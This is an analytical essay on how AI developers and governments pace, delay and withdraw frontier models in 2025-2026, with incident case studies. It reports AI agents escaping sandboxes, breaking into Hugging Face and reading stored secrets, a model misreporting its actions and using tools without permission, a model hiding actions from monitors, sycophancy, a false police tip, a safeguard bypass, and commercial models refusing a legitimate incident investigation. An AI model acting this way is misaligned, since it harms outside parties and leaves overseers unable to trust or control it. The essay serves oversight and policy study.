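The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of danger for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for capabilities that improve after testing. Signatories must therefore set something like an alert threshold, although they decide how wide to make the margin.

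Signatories must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, and give evaluators adequate time. How much time is adequate depends on the risk and the type of test. Three days, the time Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, might be enough for a few short automated tests but not for slower ones. The developer sets the schedule. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release but doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Office can request more information, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines under the AI Act.

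California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set capability thresholds. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He fears that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for real decisions.

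California also sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Meeting these deadlines uses up developers' slack, because someone has to investigate and write to the state in the same few days that engineers are trying to contain the problem. A company whose safety staff are all busy will find it hard to meet a 72-hour deadline.

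### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The US executive order of June 2026 comes closer to requiring time before release. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days beforehand, but 30 days is a maximum and the arrangement is voluntary. A developer that submits a model a week before launch adds no delay if its own tests would have taken that week anyway. President Trump had called off the signing of an earlier order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News.

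Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the largest AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but the testing framework stayed confidential. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the government to publish it. Although the framework is called voluntary, the government has some influence over releases, since OpenAI staged its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Without a public framework, other developers cannot know how much time to allow for such a request.

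Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

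Signatories to the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commit to four layers of control. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and they empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

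The Accord sets no minimum testing time, requires no reserved compute and doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race largely unchanged. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company could meet all four commitments with a three-day testing window. The board committee could still be useful, because someone other than the managers who set the launch date could tell its members that evaluators had run out of time.

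| Rule | Period | Who can lengthen it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Adequate time for evaluators | The developer, or the AI Office through pressure | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency | State lawmakers | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours to report an incident | State lawmakers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
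| US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days of access before release | The developer and the government, by agreement | Only the developer and the government |
| White House Accord | None | Each signatory may add its own | The company's chosen auditor and its board committee |

Anthropic has started to put the external layer into practice. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Mowshowitz thinks this access, like that at OpenAI, is narrower than the company promised.

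### Fourteen days or ninety

The rules above mostly concern release, but a company can use a new model to build its successor long before customers see it. According to Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before its researchers can use it to develop stronger ones. They can use it for safety and security work straight away.

Amodei proposes that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, only the company can extend the wait, and it may do so over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

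Suppose a developer finishes a significantly stronger model every six weeks and must wait before using each one for capability research. With a 14-day wait, researchers use the previous model for two weeks and the newest one for the next four. With a 60-day wait, the developer finishes another model before researchers can use the last one, so they are always one or two generations behind. With a 90-day wait, they are two or three generations behind. A longer wait also gives evaluators time to finish slow tests before a flaw in one model can affect the next.

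Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. This is generous, because if the rule applied only to major new models, a developer could keep improving an approved one in small steps. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too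 low. Research on other models continues during that delay, whereas the waiting period directly limits how much each new model can speed up research.

The exemption for safety work makes the 14 days more useful and harder to enforce. Staff can study the new model in long sessions, which is how Anthropic found the worst behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview. But a tool that helps researchers find flaws in a model's reasoning may also help them improve that reasoning. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but the blog finds nothing in his essay about anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model. METR's embedded team might be able to inspect such a log, so Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by asking it to.

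Amodei's proposals have become stricter during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block dangerous releases. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use, and added the speed limit.

A draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei now argues that states should be free to go further than federal law. The speed limit has no bill or sponsor yet.

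### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a set date, such limits would stay in place until researchers had learned enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* contains a similar idea, under which governments could block models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety.

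Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear as log-perplexity falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. Over that range, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises only from 49.7% to 50.7%, so developers would need to measure log-perplexity very precisely.

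They would also need to agree on units. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln p summing to 140 for each. The model that splits the passage into 200 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while the one that splits it into 250 has a log-perplexity of 0.56 and appears to be far past the limit. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this, provided that everyone used the same test text and nobody had trained on it.

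Unlike the compute intervals in the early company policies, perplexity reflects gains from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it a better guide than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from those gains. But Pachocki's measure applies to the base model, before reinforcement learning and tools make it more capable. Anthropic's old three-month interval was meant to catch those later improvements. Pachocki accepts that developers would need other measurements too.

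Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki has not specified a first limit or a starting date. It is also not settled who would decide that researchers had reached the milestone and could lift the limit. If the companies decided, the one closest to the limit would have the strongest reason to say that monitoring was already good enough. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the Accord's work on common standards. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work on those standards, but any of them can still refuse a limit.

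## Decisions to delay training or release

Laws and agreements have seldom forced a frontier developer to delay training or a release, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each chosen to delay several times. A developer loses sales when it postpones a release, though its staff can keep using the model for research. If it postpones training instead, it can keep selling its current products but may have weaker ones later.

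### A week of tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, rivals were hurrying to launch their own models and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He nonetheless told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests.

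The testers had to place the model at one of two safety levels. An ASL-2 model may give instructions for such weapons, but unreliably and in no more detail than an internet search would. An ASL-3 model would significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. According to a copy of the Bloomberg article on Readwise, an ASL-3 result would have required stronger safeguards. Until those were ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its responses or withhold it.

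After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called even this delay "painful" because of the competition. A different result could have delayed the release much longer, since Anthropic did not release a model under the ASL-3 standard until May. The testing was useful because the company had decided in advance what each result would mean.

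### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6

Claude Mythos turned out to be as dangerous as its testers feared. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* reports that the model found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to selected partners. Amodei later said the company had planned to release the model in February and had held back wide access for four months to build safeguards, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

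The planned February launch would have left less than a week for the internal use that exposed the model's worst behaviour, because Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely only on 24 February. Either the original plan was very tight or it had already slipped for other reasons, in which case safety work accounts for less than the full four months.

Anthropic was in a good position to wait. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, cites Ramez Naam's analysis, in which Anthropic's models went from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, though Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant much. Anthropic's annualised revenue had also grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April.

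In October Amodei wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If a rival needed six months to match Mythos, an immediate release would have given Anthropic six months to sell something nobody else had, while a four-month hold would have left it two. But Anthropic's researchers could use the model throughout the delay, so the company lost more of its commercial advantage than of its ability to build the next model.

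The partners, which included Apple, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike and Anthropic's competitor Google, used the time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic agreed to cover the first $100 million of their usage costs, but planned to charge them five times the price of its previous model, Opus, after that. Anthropic also gained from the impression that its model was uniquely powerful. Mint reports that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019 and then released it later that year. Google's participation is a reason to take the Mythos warning more seriously, since a competitor had little to gain from advertising Anthropic's model.

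The hold also delayed distillation, in which rivals train their own models on a released model's answers. Amodei did not consider this a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, but he worried that a distilled model could acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

In mid-2026 OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Officials did not have to publish their reasons, so it is hard to judge whether the delay did more good than harm. A staged release sets a developer back less than a complete hold, because the first customers can start paying and the developer can learn from how they use the model. It also does less competitive harm if the government restrains rivals too, and around the same time the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

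### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training other models that month.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

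Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model with these faults had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain described balancing persistence with staying within limits as difficult. Presumably, a model that learns to push past obstacles may also learn to treat a missing permission as one. If so, a developer that tests only whether the model finishes tasks would mistake the fault for progress.

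OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its annual developer conference, although it had expected the model to handle harder tasks with less human help. It still had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI also kept the underlying base model. According to the Journal's article, quoted by Mowshowitz, it hoped to train that model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

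On CNBC, Sam Altman presented this as a normal business decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. That makes it weaker evidence that OpenAI will sacrifice revenue for safety. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so the decision also made commercial sense. Safety and sales would conflict if a model was pleasant to use but could help attackers.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

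OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The pause covered training, evaluation and use with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was the second halt in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems.

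ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the settings of OpenAI's own services. Some of these let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions, then resumed training on 1 October.

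If OpenAI had closed only the original gap, it would have restarted with these other routes still open. Its tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, which is encouraging, but a difficult way could still exist. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

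OpenAI lost 11 days of reinforcement learning on its best models to the pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during it. The security work behind such pauses can set research back more than the pauses themselves. In August, OpenAI had written that its stricter research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some jobs remained stopped well after that summer's two-week pause ended.

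Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear. A developer that expects pauses can plan for them, for instance by keeping other work ready for the engineers and chips they would free up.

### Anthropic's wait before pretraining

In Anthropic's most recent delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

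The start of pretraining is a sensible point to stop for security, because there are no new weights to steal until it begins. The delay therefore adds no new state hazard, though Anthropic's existing models remain a danger. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, so it had people to use the time.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the gap between the top American developers is usually a few months at most, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a full six-week stop would halve it. But work did not stop completely. In a note to his essay, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale projects would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

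Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which would mean that other research recovers more than 90% of the six weeks. The two men are partly measuring different things, since Anthropic could lose several weeks in the contest for the best large model but only a few days on the way to automated AI research. If both are right, the delay sets Anthropic back a fair amount commercially and only slightly postpones the most dangerous capabilities, though the better security could still be worth it.

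### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can tell whether Anthropic waited. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

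These releases are consistent with a real delay, because postponing pretraining in November affects the following year's products, not those that were almost finished. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters for misuse, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. But the releases show that the company had not yet lost much by delaying.

The blog's third objection is that the delay was already public. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour.

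Although the prospectus makes the announcement less impressive, it also makes it more likely that the delay was real. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing also came before the original start date had passed, so the company is less likely to have missed the date for another reason and invented an explanation afterwards. Anthropic could still have expected a delay because of chips or engineering and cited security as a more respectable reason.

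The cost of the delay can't be determined from the share price either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published, but investors had been able to read about the delay for weeks. Funds that track MSCI's share indexes also had to buy the stock that day, because MSCI was adding it to those indexes.

Anthropic says it delayed to hold itself to a higher standard. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz partly accepts the company's broader claim that it has made sacrifices in the past. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

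OpenAI's pauses are also hard to date. The company did not answer when asked when its summer slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said its autumn pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which puts the start at 20 September, but Condon reported that the decision to pause came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, so anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted four weeks.

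Some results of a delay are easier to check than its dates. During the September pause, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. The record and corrected versions confirm that OpenAI did security work, but not that it stopped training during that work.

A developer could settle most of the dispute by giving its planned dates to an outside evaluator in advance. METR already has a team with broad access at Anthropic. If METR had the original schedule, it could confirm when pretraining began and how the company used its chips in the meantime, without publishing anything that would help a rival. Outsiders would then know how long the delay lasted, though the company's motives would remain uncertain.

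### Leaders, followers and rivals' responses

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a larger lead can afford more safety. The delays fit that prediction only loosely:

| Case | Developer's position | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Under pressure from rivals' launches | Release | About a week |
| Claude Mythos | Narrowly ahead, on one analysis | General release | Four months |
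| GPT-5.6 | In close competition with Anthropic | Wide access | An initial period |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | In close competition with Anthropic | Training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Behind Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's view | Release | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model | Ahead in September, in Mowshowitz's view | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's two longest delays came when it was probably ahead, and its shortest came when it was under pressure. But OpenAI cancelled a model when it was arguably behind. The developer with the strongest model also tends to encounter new dangers first, so it may delay more often even if it is no more cautious than its rivals. Anthropic held Mythos for a long time because of its capabilities, which also gave the company its lead. With so few cases, all from two companies near the front, we can't tell whether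 being ahead makes developers more willing to delay or gives them more dangers to delay for.

There is little sign that one company's delay slowed the others' releases. When OpenAI paused in the summer, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with an acceleration at Meta. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. He advised against announcing a commitment because of legal concerns. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks later.

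Google also kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But a model released in November was in training well before then, so a change in a company's pace takes time to appear in its release dates. Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining within about a month of OpenAI's pause and cancellation. This could have been a response, although Amodei did not describe it as one.

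Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's rivals Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported his September call for a slower pace. They were slower to act on it. The American and Chinese governments rejected the call. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A developer that delays therefore cannot count on either government to restrain its competitors.

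### Delays that never happened

A list of delays is little help in judging how often developers delay when they should. If a safety team asks for two more weeks and managers refuse, the model ships on time and the public sees an ordinary launch. Staff who expect a refusal may never ask, and a team that lacked time to run a test may never discover that it had a reason to ask for a delay.

Six delays would look the same in the public record whether developers had received ten serious warnings or 60, but they would have acted on 60% of the warnings in the first case and 10% in the second.

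Some delays also stay private, or come out only when someone has a reason to mention them. Bloomberg reported the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay after the model's release, and it was months before Amodei disclosed the cost of holding back Mythos. The known cases may therefore make developers look more cautious than they are, by leaving out refusals to delay, or less cautious, by leaving out private delays.

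Evaluators inside the companies could collect the missing figures by logging every request for a delay, who decided it and what happened next. They would also need to ask staff about concerns that never led to a request.

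## Withdrawals and emergency responses

A developer that finds a serious fault in a model people are already using has to repair or withdraw it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five things the developer can do: block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. The paper divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Four intervals show how well a response went: fault to detection, detection to decision, decision to containment, and containment to restored service.

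### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' concerns. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

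The user trial was a poor check because people tend to like being agreed with, and a larger trial would have had the same bias. Users' approval helped the update pass its review. It had probably also made the model more agreeable in the first place, because OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched how people used the model for two days. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. Detection had taken three days and the decision a few hours. The stopgap took a few hours and full containment about two days. Users never lost service, because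 the old version replaced the new one as it was withdrawn.

OpenAI could move quickly because it still had the previous version, which had served the same users a week earlier. The old version probably needed about as many chips, since such updates change the later stages of training and not the underlying model. No outsider had to approve the decision, and customers had had only a few days to build on the update. O'Brien and colleagues mention two earlier cases in which companies withdrew a model soon after release. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. The researchers worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products depend on.

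Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates. It also said it would treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good. This last change matters most, because in April the company had a warning but no rule requiring it to act. Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and disregard for permissions, which is consistent with that promise.

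### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government directive under export control law, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

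*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had ordered a restriction on certain users, which is the first and mildest correction on O'Brien's list, but Anthropic could comply only by using the last and harshest. A developer can block an account in seconds, but it can't select accounts by nationality if it never recorded that information. If another company has built a product on the model, the developer may not know who the final users are. After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls on nationality.

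The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The problem was therefore detected, and the decision to act made, within three days of release, and containment took place the same day. Restoring service took much longer. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could use those instead.

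Anthropic's main repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. This rolls back the model for a single request, which disrupts customers far less than losing the model entirely.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how one flaw could be exploited. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce that demonstration.

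This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, which may be able to do more than was demonstrated. Anthropic replied that the bypass worked only on requests the company had been blocking as a precaution, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But an attacker with one target may need only a narrow jailbreak, and can look for another when Anthropic blocks the first.

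The government's case is hard to assess, since its letter gave no details and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it complied. Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If so, the recall looks hard to justify on technical grounds, although this account comes from the company whose models were recalled. Anthropic also warned that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, which is plausible because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

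Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon method would have scored low on the first. An agreed scale would have let the two sides argue about a score before the shutdown instead of after it, though it would not have settled every disagreement in June.

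### The Hugging Face intrusion

An emergency can also involve a model that has not been released. In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off and in an environment meant to be sealed from the internet. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped that environment. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems to get them.

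OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the hacking evaluation but decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, responders looking into an outage found that agents had taken over an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

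The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own agents until another alert on 19 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report, that last alert came at 12:03 UTC and the first steps to stop the evaluation came at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, from OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more copy in light use. Full containment took ten days, partly because of the missed copy. OpenAI never returned the research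 model to use. It encrypted the model, closed it to researchers and accepted slower research in return for stricter controls (OpenAI, 2026).

An internal team noticed almost immediately when agents first got out on 26 May, but the decision took nearly eight weeks. Detection took 11 days if counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, but counting from May seems fairer. A rule about whom to tell would have helped more than better detection. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

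OpenAI's later 35-second stopping system would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call decided not to intervene. OpenAI is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. According to CyberScoop, the company also plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes.

Hugging Face also had difficulty responding to the attack, which ran over a weekend. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first turned to leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run itself,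 and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an emergency.

### Anthropic's review and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, where it found its first three break-ins. It found the fourth later. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access in these tests, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

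The response was quick once it began. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, and the company stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on Friday and notified the organisations on Monday. It had resumed the evaluations with new protections by the end of August.

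Detection was much slower. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, while the fourth went unnoticed for about seven. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic started looking because a competitor had published its own failure, which suggests that disclosure by one developer can help another detect its failures sooner.

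In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had watched some dangerous tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to catch incidents this rare. The first three occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so a random check of 1% of runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a check of 10% a 47% chance. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person.

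Among these cases with exact public dates, the longest delay came from a much less dramatic test. Late on Saturday 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. Clearer instructions might not be enough to prevent this, however. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

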